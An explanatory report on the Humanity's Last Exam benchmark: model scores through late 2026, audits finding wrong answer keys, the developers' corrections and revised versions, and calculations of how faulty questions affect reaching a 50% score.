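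With tools, scores stayed almost level for several months after Mythos Preview and then rose again. Claude Fable 5 scored 64.5% in June, and its successor, Fable 5.1, scored 65.6%. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, a product page from late 2026, lists Claude Fable 5.2 at 74.2%, Claude Opus 5.5 at 67.7% and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 57.2%. The page does not specify the question set, but Fable 5.2's score is far enough above 50% that it would pass on either the full set or the text-only subset.

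In October 2026, Artificial Analysis replaced the original exam in its main index with a refined version with 1,000 questions.

### A new forecast from the exam's developers

In March 2026, the exam's developers were talking about AI getting full marks. Donaldson (2026), in *Artificial intelligence ready to score full marks*, reported for GB News that AI was on the brink of a perfect score, and quoted an expert who said "we could get to it pretty quickly" if people cared about nothing else. Mail Online's headline was "AI is just one year away from beating 'Humanity's Last Exam'".

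The quoted remark is much weaker than the headline. It gives no date or probability, and AI companies have many aims besides HLE. As evidence of progress, Donaldson cited a score of 45.9% for Google's Gemini in February. That figure matches neither of the scores Google reported for Gemini 3.1 Pro and may come from an outside leaderboard. GPT-5.4 Pro had already reached 58.7% with tools by the time the article appeared.

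If the year runs from the article's publication on 30 March 2026, it has almost four months left. With tools, Fable 5.2 still misses about a quarter of the questions, and to get a perfect score a model would also have to reproduce any mistakes in the answer key.

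## Disputes over wrong answers in the exam

Some of the official answers in HLE are wrong, and experts dispute others. The exam's developers put the expert disagreement rate at about 15% for the public set, while an outside audit reported 29% in chemistry and biology. Because the judge grades against the official answers, it can mark a correct response wrong, which makes a 50% score harder to reach.

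### How wrong answers got in

The organisers did not require reviewers to spend more than five minutes checking an answer, and few people can check a graduate-level proof in that time. A clear, difficult question with a wrong answer could therefore pass review.

The organisers screened out questions that AI models could answer, which made wrong answers in the key more common among those that remained. A model can fail to match the key because the question is hard or because the key is wrong, and the screening let both kinds of question through.

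An example with invented numbers shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose people submit 100 questions and 5 have a wrong answer key. Models solve 80% of the 95 sound questions, so the organisers discard 76 and keep 19. No model's answer matches a wrong key, so all 5 faulty questions stay in too. Faulty questions then make up 21% of the 24-question exam, compared with 5% of the submissions. If the models were weaker and solved only half of the sound questions, the share would be about 10%.

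About 13,000 of more than 70,000 logged attempts, or roughly 19%, passed the screening. If every attempt with a wrong answer key passed, a 3% error rate among all attempts would be enough to produce a 15% error rate among those that passed. This calculation is simplified, since models sometimes match a wrong key and human reviewers later rejected many questions. Even so, a high error rate among the questions that passed doesn't necessarily mean that the question writers were unusually careless.

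Removing searchable questions probably raised the share of questions with wrong answers slightly further. A model with search had matched the answer key on each one removed, so most of those answers were probably correct.

### The FutureHouse audit

In July 2025, FutureHouse, an organisation that builds AI agents for searching scientific literature, published an audit reporting that 29% of the exam's text-only chemistry and biology questions had answers that directly conflicted with peer-reviewed research. FutureHouse had found some of the questions puzzling, so it asked experts in both subjects to examine the official answers and the reasoning behind them. The audit combined human review with AI analysis, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*. FutureHouse also released a smaller set of vetted questions, HLE Bio/Chem Gold.

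FutureHouse reported a 95% confidence interval of ±3.7 points. An interval that narrow would normally require about 580 questions, more than the exam has in these subjects. A standard error of 3.7 points corresponds to about 150 questions, so FutureHouse may have mislabelled the figure. If so, the 95% margin is about 7 points, and the true rate could be anywhere from 22% to 36%.

One contested question asks for the rarest noble gas on Earth in 2002, as a percentage of all terrestrial matter. Metacelsus quotes the official answer, oganesson, in *About 30% of Humanity's Last Exam chemistry/biology answers are likely wrong*, an online comment on the audit. Physicists first made oganesson in 2002. Only a few atoms have ever existed, and each decays in about a millisecond, so there was none on Earth for almost all of that year. Oganesson is in the noble-gas column of the periodic table, but chemists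 expect that it would be a solid at room temperature and more reactive than the column's other elements. Radon, the rarest noble gas found in nature, is at least as good an answer, but a model that gives it gets no credit.

Oganesson is defensible if "noble gas" means any element in that column of the periodic table, so the answer key is less clearly wrong than a miscalculated sum would be. Metacelsus complained that the question writers had aimed for "gotchas" instead of deep questions. FutureHouse blamed the incentives. The organisers offered money for questions that models failed, and models can fail trick questions as well as deep ones.

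### The developers' reply

By September 2025, Phan and colleagues had added a reply to their paper that reported two audits of 200 questions each. After the first, they removed or revised questions with common flaws, such as open-ended wording, and then audited a new sample. They estimated an expert disagreement rate of 15.4% for the public set. The margin of error for a sample of 200 is about five points, so the rate could plausibly be anywhere from 10% to 20%.

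They also reported a targeted review of biology, chemistry and health questions, the area FutureHouse had criticised. Experts disagreed with about 18% of the official answers, or 25% if one dissenting reviewer was enough to count a question as disputed.

Phan and colleagues used that difference to argue that an audit needs several reviewers per question. In some cases, one reviewer confirmed the official answer from an old paper or a basic concept that the others had missed. The difference could explain much of the gap between the two audits, since 25% is within the wider margin for FutureHouse's result and 18% is not. But counting every dissent always gives a rate at least as high as requiring agreement, whichever method is more accurate. A lone dissenter may also be the only reviewer who knows the topic well.

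They also argued that some questions draw on contributors' own research experience, which outsiders cannot easily check in the literature. That is a good reason not to count an answer as wrong just because no paper supports it, but it is a weaker reply to FutureHouse, which counted answers that published research contradicted. A contributor with unpublished results may be right and the literature wrong, but then other specialists cannot confirm the answer, and the organisers had asked for answers that specialists would accept.

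Finally, Phan and colleagues noted that some multiple-choice questions ask only for the most plausible of the options. A reviewer looking for the best possible answer may reject the official answer even though it is the best option listed. This objection is fair, but only about 24% of the exam is multiple choice. The objection also does not apply to the oganesson question, which has no options in the form that Metacelsus quoted.

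These arguments suggest that 29% overestimates the share of plainly wrong answers in chemistry and biology. They do not justify dismissing the developers' own figure of 18%, which came from a review with several experts per question.

### Corrections by the developers

The developers had tried to remove mistakes before FutureHouse's audit. During the bug bounty, which ended in March 2025, the organisers checked each reported error and consulted the question's author where necessary. They also recruited students from leading American universities to solve a sample of questions in full. When a student found a possible error, the organisers, the author and the auditors discussed it until they agreed. Neither effort covered every question, and FutureHouse found many disputed answers about four months after the bounty closed.

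After the audit, the developers kept the original 2,500 questions and created HLE-Rolling, a separate version they update. Scale AI says it is for researchers to move to once models reach the original exam's "noise ceiling", the point where mistakes in the answer key prevent scores from rising much further. CAIS released a new version on 17 September 2026, after a year of corrections based on internal checks and feedback from outside experts.

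Because the developers kept the original exam fixed, scores from 2025 and 2026 remain comparable. Scores on HLE-Rolling don't directly measure how much the errors had lowered those scores, because the developers also replaced some easy questions with harder ones from the private set. Corrections should raise a model's score, while the harder questions should lower it.

### HLE-Verified

A team at Alibaba, the Chinese company behind the Qwen models, went through the whole exam independently. Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HLE-Verified*, sorted the 2,500 questions into three groups:

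- **Verified:** 668 questions, which they kept unchanged.
- **Revised:** 1,143 questions, which they corrected and checked again.
- **Uncertain:** 689 questions, which they could not settle with the expertise and evidence they had.

In the first stage, outside experts judged the question, the answer and the written reasoning separately. AI models also tried each question eight times, which helped reveal cases where they consistently disagreed with the answer key. Internal experts then made the final decision. In the second stage, two independent teams proposed repairs to each flawed question, AI models made further suggestions, and internal experts chose or combined the proposals.

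More than 668 of the official answers are probably right. The team verified a question only when it had positive evidence, and many revisions corrected only the written reasoning, which does not affect a model's score. The team classified most of the disputed questions in engineering and the humanities as uncertain because it could not check them reliably.

Some of the corrections are clear. One question asks for the dimension of a certain space in algebraic geometry. The official formula failed when the team checked small cases, and the correct one is *n*(*n* + 1)/2. Other corrections are more debatable. One computer science question concerns speculative decoding, in which a draft model proposes text and a target model accepts or rejects it. It asks what share of proposals the target accepts if both are the same model. The official answer was less than 1, because small numerical differences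 on real hardware can make the two runs disagree. Zhai and colleagues changed it to exactly 1, which is correct in theory, but an engineer who has run such a system could reasonably prefer the original answer.

The team tested models on the original and revised versions, using only text questions and averaging five attempts at each. The table shows six of the models. The last two columns cover only questions where the team had changed the question or the answer.

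| Model | All text questions, original | All text questions, revised | Changed questions, original | Changed questions, revised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4% | 48.2% | 19.0% | 48.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.0% | 46.8% | 20.0% | 50.2% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 33.4% | 43.3% | 14.4% | 52.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30.0% | 38.8% | 14.2% | 48.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 24.9% | 36.4% | 7.9% | 47.5% |
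| Grok 4.1 Fast | 19.9% | 29.0% | 8.3% | 43.1% |

Every model gained between 7 and 12 points overall, but none passed 50%. The models' calibration also improved. On the changed questions, GPT-5.2's calibration error fell from 63% to 28%, so some of the apparent overconfidence came from mistakes in the exam.

These scores also allow a rough estimate of how many questions the team changed. GPT-5.2 gained 38.0 points on the changed questions and 9.95 points on all text questions. If its score on the unchanged questions stayed the same, the changed questions make up 9.95 ÷ 38.0, or 26%, of the text-only subset. Four other models in the table give almost the same result. The 26% is well above the developers' estimate of 15.4%, but it includes repairs to wording and notation as well as wrong answers.

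The repaired questions were surprisingly easy for the weaker models. Grok 4.1 Fast scored 43% on them, but its overall score implies only about 24% on the unchanged questions. One explanation may be that the original screening removed easy questions with correct answer keys but let through easy questions with wrong ones. The other possibility is that the revised answers favour the answers AI models tend to give, because models helped to find the errors and propose the repairs. If so, the revised scores are somewhat too high.

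### HLE-Diamond and the retirement of the original exam

CAIS and Scale AI also produced HLE-Diamond, a set of 1,000 questions, half on reasoning and half on knowledge. Artificial Analysis adopted it for its main index on 27 October 2026. Artificial Analysis called the set "refined" but did not say how the developers had selected the questions or whether they had rechecked the answers.

Artificial Analysis did not give a specific reason for the switch to HLE-Diamond. Errors in the original exam are a likely reason, since the company removed or revised faulty questions in another of its tests in the same update. Secrecy was not the reason, even though the company emphasised private tests in its announcement. *Intelligence Benchmarking*, the company's description of its methods, lists HLE-Diamond as not private.

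Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest score on HLE-Diamond at launch, 68% without tools, followed by GPT-6 Astra with 64%. Both scored 78% on the reasoning questions, but on the knowledge questions Claude Opus 5.5 scored 58% and GPT-6 Astra scored 50%. Half of HLE-Diamond tests knowledge, while 41% of the original exam is mathematics, so a model's scores on the two exams could differ because of the mix of questions as well as the corrections.

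Artificial Analysis moved the original exam to its list of legacy tests, alongside GPQA Diamond and MMLU-Pro. It still uses the exam's text-only multiple-choice questions in its Decision Index, where models may decline to answer.

### What errors do to the 50% threshold

To estimate how often a model answers *sound* questions correctly, let *f* be the share of faulty questions, *a* the model's accuracy on sound questions and *c* the share of faulty questions on which it matches the key anyway. Then:

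score = (1 − *f*) × *a* + *f* × *c*

The simplest assumption is that a model earns no points on faulty questions. If 15.4% of the questions are faulty, it must answer 59% of the sound ones correctly (50 ÷ 0.846) to score 50% overall. By the same calculation, GPT-5.2 Pro's score of 36.6% without tools corresponds to 43% accuracy on the sound questions.

This treats every disputed answer as wrong, although experts can reject an answer that is correct. It also assumes that models never match a faulty key, which the HLE-Verified results contradict. On the questions that Zhai and colleagues later changed, models scored between 8% and 20% under the original key. Some of those questions had only a flaw in the wording, so a model could match the key and be right. A model can also match a wrong key by making the same mistake as the question's author, by guessing, or by having seen the answer in its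 training data.

The table below shows how much these assumptions matter. It uses the developers' disagreement rate and the 26% implied by HLE-Verified, first assuming that models score zero on faulty questions and then that they score 14.4%, as GPT-5.2 Thinking did. The last two columns convert the no-tools scores of GPT-5.2 Pro and Gemini 3 Deep Think, the highest-scoring system without tools in 2025.

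| Faulty questions | Credit on faulty questions | Accuracy on sound questions needed to score 50% | GPT-5.2 Pro (scored 36.6%) | Gemini 3 Deep Think (scored 41.0%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15.4% | 0% | 59.1% | 43.3% | 48.5% |
| 15.4% | 14.4% | 56.5% | 40.6% | 45.8% |
| 26% | 0% | 67.6% | 49.5% | 55.4% |
| 26% | 14.4% | 62.5% | 44.4% | 50.3% |

GPT-5.2 Pro stays below 50% in every case. Deep Think passes 50% only with the higher fault rate, and even then the result depends on how often its answers match faulty keys. If it matched 19% of them, which was Gemini 3 Pro's score on the changed questions, its accuracy on sound questions would be 48.7%.

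Applying a 29% fault rate to the whole exam would give even higher figures, but FutureHouse examined only chemistry and biology. Mathematics makes up a much larger part of the exam, and its answers are usually easier to prove or disprove. Even so, about 37% of the mathematics questions that failed Zhai and colleagues' first check had an invalid answer.

If 26% of the questions were faulty and models got no credit for them, no model could score above 74%. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 74.2% with tools in late 2026, so either fewer than 26% of the questions are faulty or the model's answers match some of the faulty answer keys.
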